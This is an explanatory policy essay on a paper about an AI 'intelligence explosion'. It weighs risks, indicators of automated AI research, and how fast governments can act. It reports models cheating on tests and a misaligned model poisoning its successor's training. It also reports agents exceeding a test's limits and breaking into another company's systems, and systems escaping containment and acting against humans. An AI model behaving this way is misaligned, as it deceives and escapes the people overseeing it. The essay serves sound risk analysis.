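The authors describe three dangers: society could have too little time to adapt, people could lose control of AI, and a few people could gain too much control over everyone else.

People who build AI often notice faults during their ordinary work. For example, an engineer who reads training logs every day may spot that a model has begun to cheat on its tests. Chan and colleagues expect that if AI systems take over this work, people will lose both the opportunity and the expertise to find and fix problems.

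Developers could have AI systems monitor one another, and to some extent they already must. Dawn Song, one of the 22 authors, told the Wall Street Journal that monitoring AI agents now requires AI because human ability alone is not enough, according to 정 (2026), in *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"*, an article for the Korean news site iNews24. However, Chan and colleagues call reliable oversight by AI an unsolved problem and write that recent generations of systems have become harder to oversee.

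A misaligned AI system, meaning one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, could also pass those aims on to its successor. The authors warn that it could "poison" the successor's development in this way, which it can do if it writes the next model's training examples or scores its answers. This could happen without any plan. For example, a model that scores confident answers too highly will train a more confident successor, which may then overrate confidence even more.

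An explosion would give such faults more chances to go unnoticed. If each new generation had a 5% chance of containing a serious fault that nobody noticed before the next generation was built, ten generations would have about a 40% chance of containing at least one such fault. If those ten generations took a decade, people would have years of experience with each system to help them find the fault, but if they took a year, the faulty system might have helped to build several others before anyone found it.

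Misaligned systems might also escape the measures developers use to contain them. The authors cite the Hugging Face incident of 2026, in which OpenAI agents went beyond the intended limits of a test and broke into another company's systems. They write that more capable systems might keep running outside their operators' infrastructure and act against human interests. The worst outcome they consider is human extinction.

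Lambert (2026) writes in *Where I stand on RSI* that the step from incidents like this to extinction "feels very religious". It is a long step, because agents that break through one limit have not shown that they have lasting aims or could survive people's attempts to shut them down. But the incident does show that a leading developer could not reliably keep its agents within the limits it had set, and it was not an isolated case. Olson reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models acted in ways that outside evaluators would consider problematic, though most had caused no known real-world harm.

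In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power (cited in Alexander, *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, 2026). The question was about AI in general, so the answers don't show how much of that risk the respondents would attribute to an intelligence explosion.

AI could also accelerate safety research, as Chan and colleagues point out. Anthropic's experiment, in which Claude agents outdid two human researchers on a safety problem, is an early example. It worked because the agents had a score to improve. Much of safety research has no such score, and a misaligned system might produce work that looked convincing but left the system's own faults in place. More safety research would therefore help only to the extent that people, or AI systems they had good reason to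 trust, could tell whether it was sound.

### How a small lead could become decisive

Courts, legislatures, companies and states can restrain one another partly because none of them is overwhelmingly more capable than the rest. A regulator can question a company's engineers and understand the answers, and a general planning a surprise attack has to worry that the other side will detect it. Chan and colleagues argue that such checks work only while nobody can "vastly out-think and out-execute the others".

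An intelligence explosion could make a small lead much larger. If one developer is three months ahead of another and software quality doubles every 4.5 months, the leader's software is about 1.6 times as good. At ten times that pace, software quality doubles more than six times in three months, and the leader's software is about 100 times as good. This assumes that the rival stays three months behind. Software that is 100 times as efficient also would not make an army 100 times as strong. But the authors think a modest lead in military research or operations could become decisive in cyberspace, because the work there is almost entirely digital.

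The same could happen within a country. Anyone who wants to seize power today needs the cooperation of many soldiers, officials and engineers, and some may refuse. If AI systems did those jobs, a would-be ruler would need far fewer people to cooperate. The authors also suggest that someone with secret access to the best systems could use them to persuade key decision-makers.

In GovAI's summary, Chan and colleagues write that the mere prospect of a decisive lead could provoke an international conflict. A government that expected its rival to be able to disable its defences within six months could decide to attack before then, even if the rival had no hostile plans. Governments only have to believe that an intelligence explosion is coming, so the danger could remain serious even if diminishing returns or a shortage of chips made one impossible.

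The authors expect the spread of technology to help preserve the balance of power, since rivals can copy methods and use openly available models. They cite an estimate that open models are about four months behind the best closed ones. That gap is short today, but if AI progress were ten times faster, four months would bring as much progress as 40 months at the current rate. Technology would have to spread faster as AI sped up to preserve the balance. Its spread also helps less when a company keeps its strongest model to itself.

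Defenders might benefit more than attackers in some fields, which could even make the world more stable. Williams says that in 2026 AI systems found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software. A software company can repair such a flaw if it finds it before an attacker exploits it. Which side gains more depends largely on who has access to the best systems and how quickly users install repairs.

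### Comparing an explosion with earlier technologies

Chan and colleagues do not compare the effects of an intelligence explosion with those of earlier technologies in any detail. They note that AI companies are investing a larger share of US economic output than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme did combined. But the size of an investment is a poor guide to its effects; the discovery of penicillin, for example, had large effects and cost far less than the Apollo programme.

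A proper comparison would have to separate the effects of an explosion from those of AI in general. Williams helps with this by distinguishing the direction in which people expect AI to go from how fast and how far they expect it to go. Many people in AI safety expect AI to automate AI research within a few years, quickly become superintelligent, and transform the world soon afterwards. Williams is sympathetic to sceptics of this view, partly because extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. But he thinks their arguments show at most that the changes will be slower, more uneven and less dramatic, and that the best of them are not arguments against the direction. He considers none of the arguments conclusive, so he wants governments and other institutions to take seriously the possibility that the sceptics are wrong.

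Some critics doubt only the timetable, but Newport rejects superintelligence altogether in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*. AI's results in mathematics make that position harder to defend than doubt about the timetable.

If AI took forty years to surpass experts in most fields, it might still become the most consequential technology in history, but there would have been no intelligence explosion. A comparison would support the authors' claim only if it showed what the speed itself changed. Smith has similar doubts about the AI safety debate, which he thinks may focus too much on whether an explosion will happen.

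The comparison also depends on how we count changes that would have happened anyway. If MacAskill and Moorhouse are right, a single decade could bring as much new technology as the century that produced antibiotics, nuclear weapons and computers, a bigger change than any one of those inventions brought. Yet without an intelligence explosion, the world would reach the same technology about ninety years later. Farming changed how almost everyone lived for thousands of years, and it is not obvious that getting new technology about ninety years earlier should rank above that.

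If people permanently lost control of AI, or if one government gained power that nobody could ever challenge, the effects could outlast those of any earlier invention. The claim that an intelligence explosion could be the most consequential development in history therefore rests mainly on the outcomes with the thinnest evidence. There is a stronger case that its effects would be very large, because that would require only some of the expected cures, conflicts or accidents to arrive years early.

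## Why governments might have little time to act

Chan and colleagues end their paper by warning that "once an intelligence explosion begins, the window for action may close". This goes further than premise 6, which is only that an explosion would move faster than normal policymaking. The warning combines that claim with two others, that outsiders might not see an explosion start and that action might become harder once it was under way. Each could be true without the others. For example, a government could miss the start of a slow explosion, or follow a fast one closely and still fail to pass a law in time.

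### The timetable and the speed of lawmaking

In the paper's calculation, the pace of AI progress doubles about nine and a half months after full automation and reaches ten times its starting level after about 17 months. The European Union's AI Act took more than three years to go from the European Commission's proposal in April 2021 to entry into force in August 2024. Its rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, began to apply a year after that.

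California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) was introduced in January 2025 and took effect in January 2026. But it followed a stricter bill from February 2024, which the governor vetoed.

| Months from the start | Paper's calculation, from full automation | Lawmaking, from the first proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 9.5 | Pace has doubled | – |
| 12 | Pace is about 2.7 times the starting level | SB 53 takes effect |
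| 17 | Pace is ten times the starting level | – |
| 23 | The equation has broken down | SB 53 takes effect, counting from the vetoed bill |
| 39 | – | EU AI Act enters into force |
| 51 | – | EU rules for general-purpose models apply |

If legislators proposed a law on the day of full automation and moved as quickly as California did, AI software would be about 13 times as good by the time the law took effect. At the EU's speed, the law would take effect 22 months after progress reached the tenfold pace.

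Governments can move much faster in a crisis. In March 2020, the US Congress passed a relief law worth about $2 trillion just over two weeks after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic. However, much of that money went out through tax offices, banks and benefit systems that already existed. An emergency law to slow automated AI research would need inspectors who can recognise such research, as well as tools for checking that companies comply. Governments would have to put most of this in place first.

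The paper's timeline starts at full automation, which had not happened by late 2026, so the years before it are also warning time. If full automation comes in mid-2028, when the paper's extrapolation suggests AI could complete projects of several months, the tenfold pace would arrive in late 2029, about 38 months after the paper appeared. That is almost as long as the AI Act took, and a law like SB 53 could be in force well before full automation.

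Most of this 17-month warning period would disappear if automation immediately made progress several times faster, as Forethought expects. Partial automation can also speed up research before full automation arrives, and METR's finding of a doubled pace at Anthropic suggests that it already has. Governments that start only after full automation will therefore probably be too late, but those that started in 2026 might still have time to pass ordinary legislation.

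### Whether outsiders would see an explosion begin

AI companies usually use a new model for their own research before they sell it. Toner and colleagues describe a scenario in which AI research accelerates enormously in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems start operating outside the company and suddenly have a very large impact.

Existing laws would do little to prevent this. Chan and colleagues write that current reporting rules do not adequately cover a company's use of AI in its own research or do not specify what the company must measure. Toner and colleagues add that the EU's AI Act may not apply to a system that a company uses only internally and outside the EU.

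METR's study of Anthropic suggests that detection would be hard even with a company's help. Lorica notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Secrecy was only part of the difficulty, as METR reports that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it.

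That uncertainty would matter a great deal if a law imposed controls on any company whose progress had doubled in speed. METR's main estimate for Anthropic was a speedup of about 2, so the controls would have applied. When METR included models from other companies, the estimate fell to 1.4, and the controls would not have applied. A company with billions of dollars at stake would argue for the method that gave the lower estimate.

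Measurement also takes time. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. If an equally long study began when the pace doubled in the paper's calculation, the pace would be about 2.7 times its starting level when the study ended and would reach ten times its starting level five months later. METR's review of the risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July appeared on 5 November, almost four months later. At ten times the old pace, a delay that long would cover progress that used to take more than three years.

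To shorten such delays, Chan and colleagues want companies to report a standard set of figures to governments and outside auditors. The figures most relevant to the start of an intelligence explosion are the share of research contributions that come from AI systems and how fast algorithms become more efficient. Companies would also report how they decide to expand internal use of a new system, whether AI takes part in high-stakes research decisions, who oversees it, and any incidents.

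Toner and colleagues' workshop produced a longer list of possible indicators. Some would give earlier warning than others, and most could mislead:

| Indicator | What a change could mean | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on tests of research skills | AI can do a kind of work before companies rely on it for that work | In January 2026, the workshop's organisers knew of no tests for proposing ideas or leading research |
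| Size of the tasks staff give to AI | AI is taking over whole projects | Companies may keep records that are hard to compare |
| Computing power for experiments that AI designed | Managers trust AI's research judgement | The figures are commercially sensitive |
| Hiring and lay-offs | A company expects to automate certain jobs | AI may sideline staff before hiring changes |
| Gap between internal and public models | The best model is worth more for research than for sale | A delay for safety testing would look the same |
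| Compute needed to reach a fixed training result | Algorithms are improving faster | It misses gains from later stages of training |

### Why new data might not settle the argument

Even with complete figures, governments might not be able to tell whether an explosion was coming. Toner and colleagues found that workshop participants with strong views mostly fell into two groups. One expected rapid progress to extremely advanced AI, and the other expected slower progress that would level off while AI was still worse than people at some important things. Each group's assumptions let it explain away evidence for the other's view.

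People interpreted the same evidence differently depending on how fast they expected AI to progress. AI models at the time struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. People who expected slow progress took this as a sign of limited general intelligence. People who expected fast progress blamed the software connecting the models to the computer, and predicted that the models would catch up quickly once it improved. When AI automated more research tasks, those who expected fast progress thought this would speed up the automation of everything else, while those who expected slow progress thought AI was using up the tasks that are unusually easy to describe and check.

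The report describes four ways automation could proceed. It could lead to an intelligence explosion, start a loop that fizzles out, or be held back permanently by tasks AI cannot do. In the fourth scenario, people keep finding new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do, so progress is fast but people remain central to it.

Suppose Anthropic's figure for the share of research that AI leads rose from 26% to 60%. All four accounts would predict that rise, so to tell which was right, a government would need to know whether AI models were improving faster as the share rose, and whether the remaining 40% was old work that AI still could not do or work that had not existed a year earlier.

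Toner and colleagues also suggest watching how quickly AI moves from writing code to running experiments, then to proposing ideas, and finally to leading research. Full automation requires all four, but there may be little data on AI's ability to lead research until shortly before full automation. Tests of the more advanced skills are expensive to build. Kinniment and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that the abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

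In a Substack note, Narayanan argues that people were reading far too much into Anthropic's 26% figure. He writes that giving tasks to AI is different from automating them, and that automating tasks is different from automating the whole research process, speeding up progress or causing an intelligence explosion. Many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they release software only moderately faster, and it is unclear how much users have gained. He expects the same in AI research, with people still doing the essential work between tasks because nobody can specify that work well enough to hand it over.

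METR's study is some evidence against this, because it measured how fast the models improved rather than how much work the staff produced. But it mostly covered well-defined tasks, the kind Narayanan expects AI to take over. He also points out that people notice higher productivity immediately but recognize real scientific progress only in retrospect.

A government that waits for experts to agree may not act until an intelligence explosion is well under way. This is a good reason to prepare while the risk is still uncertain. But if no evidence could convince people that an explosion was not coming, a government could use the threat to justify emergency powers indefinitely.

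### Why some defences would fall behind

A fast-moving technology leaves less time to respond, but this matters less if AI speeds up the response equally. Chan and colleagues argue that in some fields it would not. For example, AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads from person to person on its own, while people have to manufacture, distribute and administer a vaccine.

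Suppose attackers can design one dangerous virus a year, and a vaccine takes a month to design and another year to manufacture and distribute. If AI makes all design work ten times as fast, the attackers can design a new virus about every five weeks. Designing the vaccine now takes three days, but manufacturing and distributing it still takes a year. About ten more viruses could appear before everyone had the vaccine against the first. Very few people would want to release such a virus, so the example exaggerates the likely number of outbreaks. But it shows why speeding up both sides' research equally can still favour the attacker.

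The order in which abilities arrive could make this worse. A model that can help design viruses might appear before developers find reliable ways to stop people from misusing it.

Cyber defence may keep pace better because attack and defence both happen largely inside computers. An AI system that finds a flaw in a program can often help fix it, and the program's maker can send the fix to millions of users within hours. Chan and colleagues acknowledge in a note that human organisations could still slow defenders down. An attacker needs nobody's approval, but a hospital, for instance, may have to test the fix on its own equipment and wait for a quiet night to restart its systems.

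Governments can complete some of the slow steps in advance. They cannot manufacture a vaccine against an unknown virus, but they can pay for factories that switch quickly between vaccines and for better ways to detect outbreaks. Both would also help against natural pandemics. In the example above, cutting manufacturing and distribution from a year to three months would do far more good than designing the vaccine in one day instead of three.

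### Whether acting later would be harder

The paper's claim that the window for government action may close requires both that time be short and that action become harder as an intelligence explosion goes on.

One possible reason is that any delay would hold up more progress as AI research sped up. A three-month review of a new model holds up three months of progress at today's pace, but would hold up 30 months' worth at ten times that pace. Companies would press regulators much harder to skip the review, and so would patients waiting for treatments and generals worried about a rival country. Chan and colleagues describe an intelligence explosion as an unprecedentedly rapid series of decisions about training and deployment, so regulators would face this pressure repeatedly.

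Agreements between rivals could also become harder to reach. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that some solutions, such as agreements to share power after AI matches human abilities, are feasible only if work on them begins before an explosion. Two countries both have a reason to promise to share power when each thinks it has an even chance of falling behind, but once one is clearly ahead, it has much less to gain from the promise.

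In other ways, acting could become easier. Most politicians had little reason to think about pandemic law until COVID-19 made it a main concern in early 2020. A visible intelligence explosion might similarly produce support for measures that seem extreme today. Governments could also use AI to draft rules and monitor companies. The research would still depend on large data centres, which governments could order to shut down.

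Halting the research is useful only if officials know which data centres are doing it, have the legal power to stop them, and trust that other countries will not continue. Chan and colleagues want governments to settle these questions beforehand.

Rapid progress inside AI companies may also take time to have large effects outside them. Toner and colleagues explain that the length of this delay depends partly on how much data an AI system needs to learn a new kind of work. If AI systems could learn to run a factory from a few examples, the delay might be short. If they needed large amounts of data from real factories, or years of trial and error, governments would have more time to respond. The workshop participants disagreed about which was more likely, but researchers could start testing now whether newer models learn unfamiliar tasks from less data.

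The evidence that governments will run out of time to act is therefore weaker than the evidence that lawmaking is slow. The paper's model does not include a point after which governments can no longer act, but during an intelligence explosion they would lose the chance to use measures that take years to build.

### What the time argument supports

Chan and colleagues ask governments to gain visibility into AI research, develop ways to steer and constrain an intelligence explosion, and prepare for its effects. The shortage of time is a much stronger reason for some parts of these requests than for others.

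The case for acting early is clearest for measures that make AI progress visible. If companies begin reporting only after progress has sped up, nobody will know exactly how fast it was before. Besides regular reports, the paper suggests placing independent auditors inside some AI companies, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at nuclear power plants.

Reporting rules can backfire, though. Some people with government experience told the Georgetown workshop that frontier companies were already willing to share information informally. Toner and colleagues warn that a strict legal duty could give company lawyers more say over what to disclose, and so reduce what officials learn. They suggest that governments also use voluntary partnerships, invited testimony and protections for whistleblowers. Most existing protections cover reports of illegal conduct, so an employee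 who reveals something alarming but lawful may not be covered.

Governments would need stronger powers to steer and constrain an intelligence explosion. The options include setting safety conditions for further development, running research on networks with no outside connection, and developing ways to pause particular work in a data centre. In GovAI's summary, Chan and colleagues also mention a "speed limit on capabilities growth". This would require an agreed measure of AI progress, which researchers still lack.

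The possibility that governments will have little time to act is a good reason to build these tools early, especially technology for checking that other countries are keeping an agreement. But it is not a reason to start using them immediately.

The Hinton–Bengio paper warns that a government could abuse such powers to favour one company, and it counts delayed progress as a drawback. If a disease kills 200,000 people a year, a pause that delayed the cure by six months would lead to 100,000 more deaths.

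Governments can prepare for the effects with emergency plans, defences against biological attacks, and safeguards to keep their own use of AI within the law. Chan and colleagues point out that legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to establish, so an early start is most valuable for this kind of preparation. They also suggest using AI to help governments respond faster, though officials would then depend on the same kind of system they were trying to control.

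### Is an explosion the wrong thing to prepare for?

Smith increasingly doubts that the AI safety debate is about the right question. He writes that almost every discussion he hears in San Francisco is about whether recursive self-improvement is near and whether to "pace the frontier", meaning to deliberately slow or pause AI progress to prevent an intelligence explosion.

Many of the dangers of AI depend on what it can do rather than on how suddenly it learned to do it. A model that helps terrorists design a virus is equally dangerous whether it resulted from five years of steady progress or five months of explosive progress. Governments that see an intelligence explosion as the only serious threat may relax once someone persuades them that it won't happen.

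Lawmaking is also slow compared with steady AI progress. If training efficiency kept doubling every 4.5 months, it would improve about 400-fold in the 39 months that the EU's AI Act took to enter into force. Governments would therefore struggle to keep up even if Ramez Naam is right that no intelligence explosion is imminent.

The speed of AI progress still affects which measures can work. A government that has ten years before AI reaches a dangerous ability can try a rule, see how it fails and replace it, but with only one year it may get a single attempt. The best answer to Smith's doubt is to start with measures that would help at either speed and hold in reserve those that only make sense in an intelligence explosion.

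Kapoor and colleagues raise a different objection. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast this happens. In their view, many AI company leaders treat superintelligence as so powerful that institutions hardly matter. They are surprised that some of the industry's fiercest critics share this view, since those critics rely mainly on slowing AI down to keep people safe.

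On this account, governments have more time than the paper's timetable suggests. Even if software improved a hundredfold in a year, schools, courts and hospitals would need years to reorganise their work around it. Kapoor and colleagues agree that slowing down can provide valuable time, but they expect very capable models to remain widely available. They therefore want more effort to go into **resilience**, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, which they call the most neglected defence against AI risks.

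Their argument is convincing about benefits but applies differently to threats. Slow organisational change delays a hospital's defences as well as its use of AI, and an attacker does not have to wait for the hospital to reorganise. Slow institutions could therefore give society more time to adjust to AI in ordinary work while leaving it less able to cope with an attack.

Both groups support some of the same measures. Kapoor and colleagues plan to test regularly whether AI can carry out open-ended research, partly to get early warning of recursive self-improvement. Chan and colleagues want better medical defences and emergency plans, which are forms of resilience. The groups disagree more about which measures should come first. If slow institutions are the main problem, reforming them should take priority over controlling the pace of AI research.

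### Preparing at a modest probability

Whether early preparation is worthwhile depends on its cost, the chance of an explosion, the damage an explosion would do and how much of that damage the preparation would prevent. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a harmful explosion, and a set of measures costing $1 billion would reduce the damage by a tenth. The measures are worth the money if the damage would exceed:

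$1 billion ÷ (0.05 × 0.1) = $200 billion

Reporting rules, emergency plans and research into verification would be worthwhile even if the chance of an intelligence explosion were only 0.5%, as long as the damage would exceed $2 trillion. The COVID-19 pandemic did far more damage than that. A person can therefore think an explosion unlikely and still support these measures.

The same reasoning gives much weaker support to expensive measures. If a long pause in AI development cost $500 billion and also reduced the damage by a tenth, a 5% chance would justify it only if the damage exceeded $100 trillion, which is close to the world's annual economic output. People who think an explosion could cause human extinction would say the damage exceeds that. But if the possible loss is large enough, this kind of calculation can justify almost anything, so it is essential to ask whether a measure would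 reduce the risk.

*Preparing for Automated AI R&D*, a report from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, proposes five tests for early policies. Such policies should focus on serious and irreversible harms, slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, bring benefits even if automated research and its risks prove unlikely, avoid systematically disadvantaging cautious companies and countries, and avoid creating a regulator that somebody is likely to misuse. The report lists 23 measures as able to pass these tests.

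*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, an article based on the report, recommends extending the US lead over China to allow more time for managing risks. But a lead provides more time only if the leading country is willing to use some of it to slow down. The prospect of a decisive lead could also provoke a rival to attack, which would leave everyone with less time.

### What early rules could get wrong

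A law written today could require companies to report the wrong thing. In early 2025, a legislator might reasonably have asked companies to report the share of their code that AI writes. At Anthropic that share had passed 80% by May 2026, so it has little room left to rise and would reveal almost nothing about an approaching explosion. Toner and colleagues worry that companies would have to keep following this kind of rule after researchers had found better indicators.

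Legislators would also have to decide which companies to cover. Chan and colleagues suggest applying the strongest requirements to companies whose systems are either at the frontier of AI research ability or above a fixed level of it. If a rule covered only the frontier, a company one year behind could escape it with a system as dangerous as last year's best. But a rule that used only a fixed level might cover three companies today and hundreds of small firms a few years later, because AI keeps getting cheaper.

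Regulation can also discourage companies from being open. The public knows more about automated research at Anthropic than at most of its competitors, partly because Anthropic let METR study it. If a regulator responded by restricting only Anthropic, other companies would learn to refuse such studies. Requiring the same reports from every frontier developer would avoid this, as long as officials could tell when a company left something out.

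Some of these mistakes would be easier to correct if a law let an expert agency update the list of indicators and made emergency powers expire unless legislators renewed them. The agency would need enough skilled staff to understand what companies sent it. IFP recommends at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that works with companies on testing AI. One start-up working on self-improving AI has already raised about eight times that amount.
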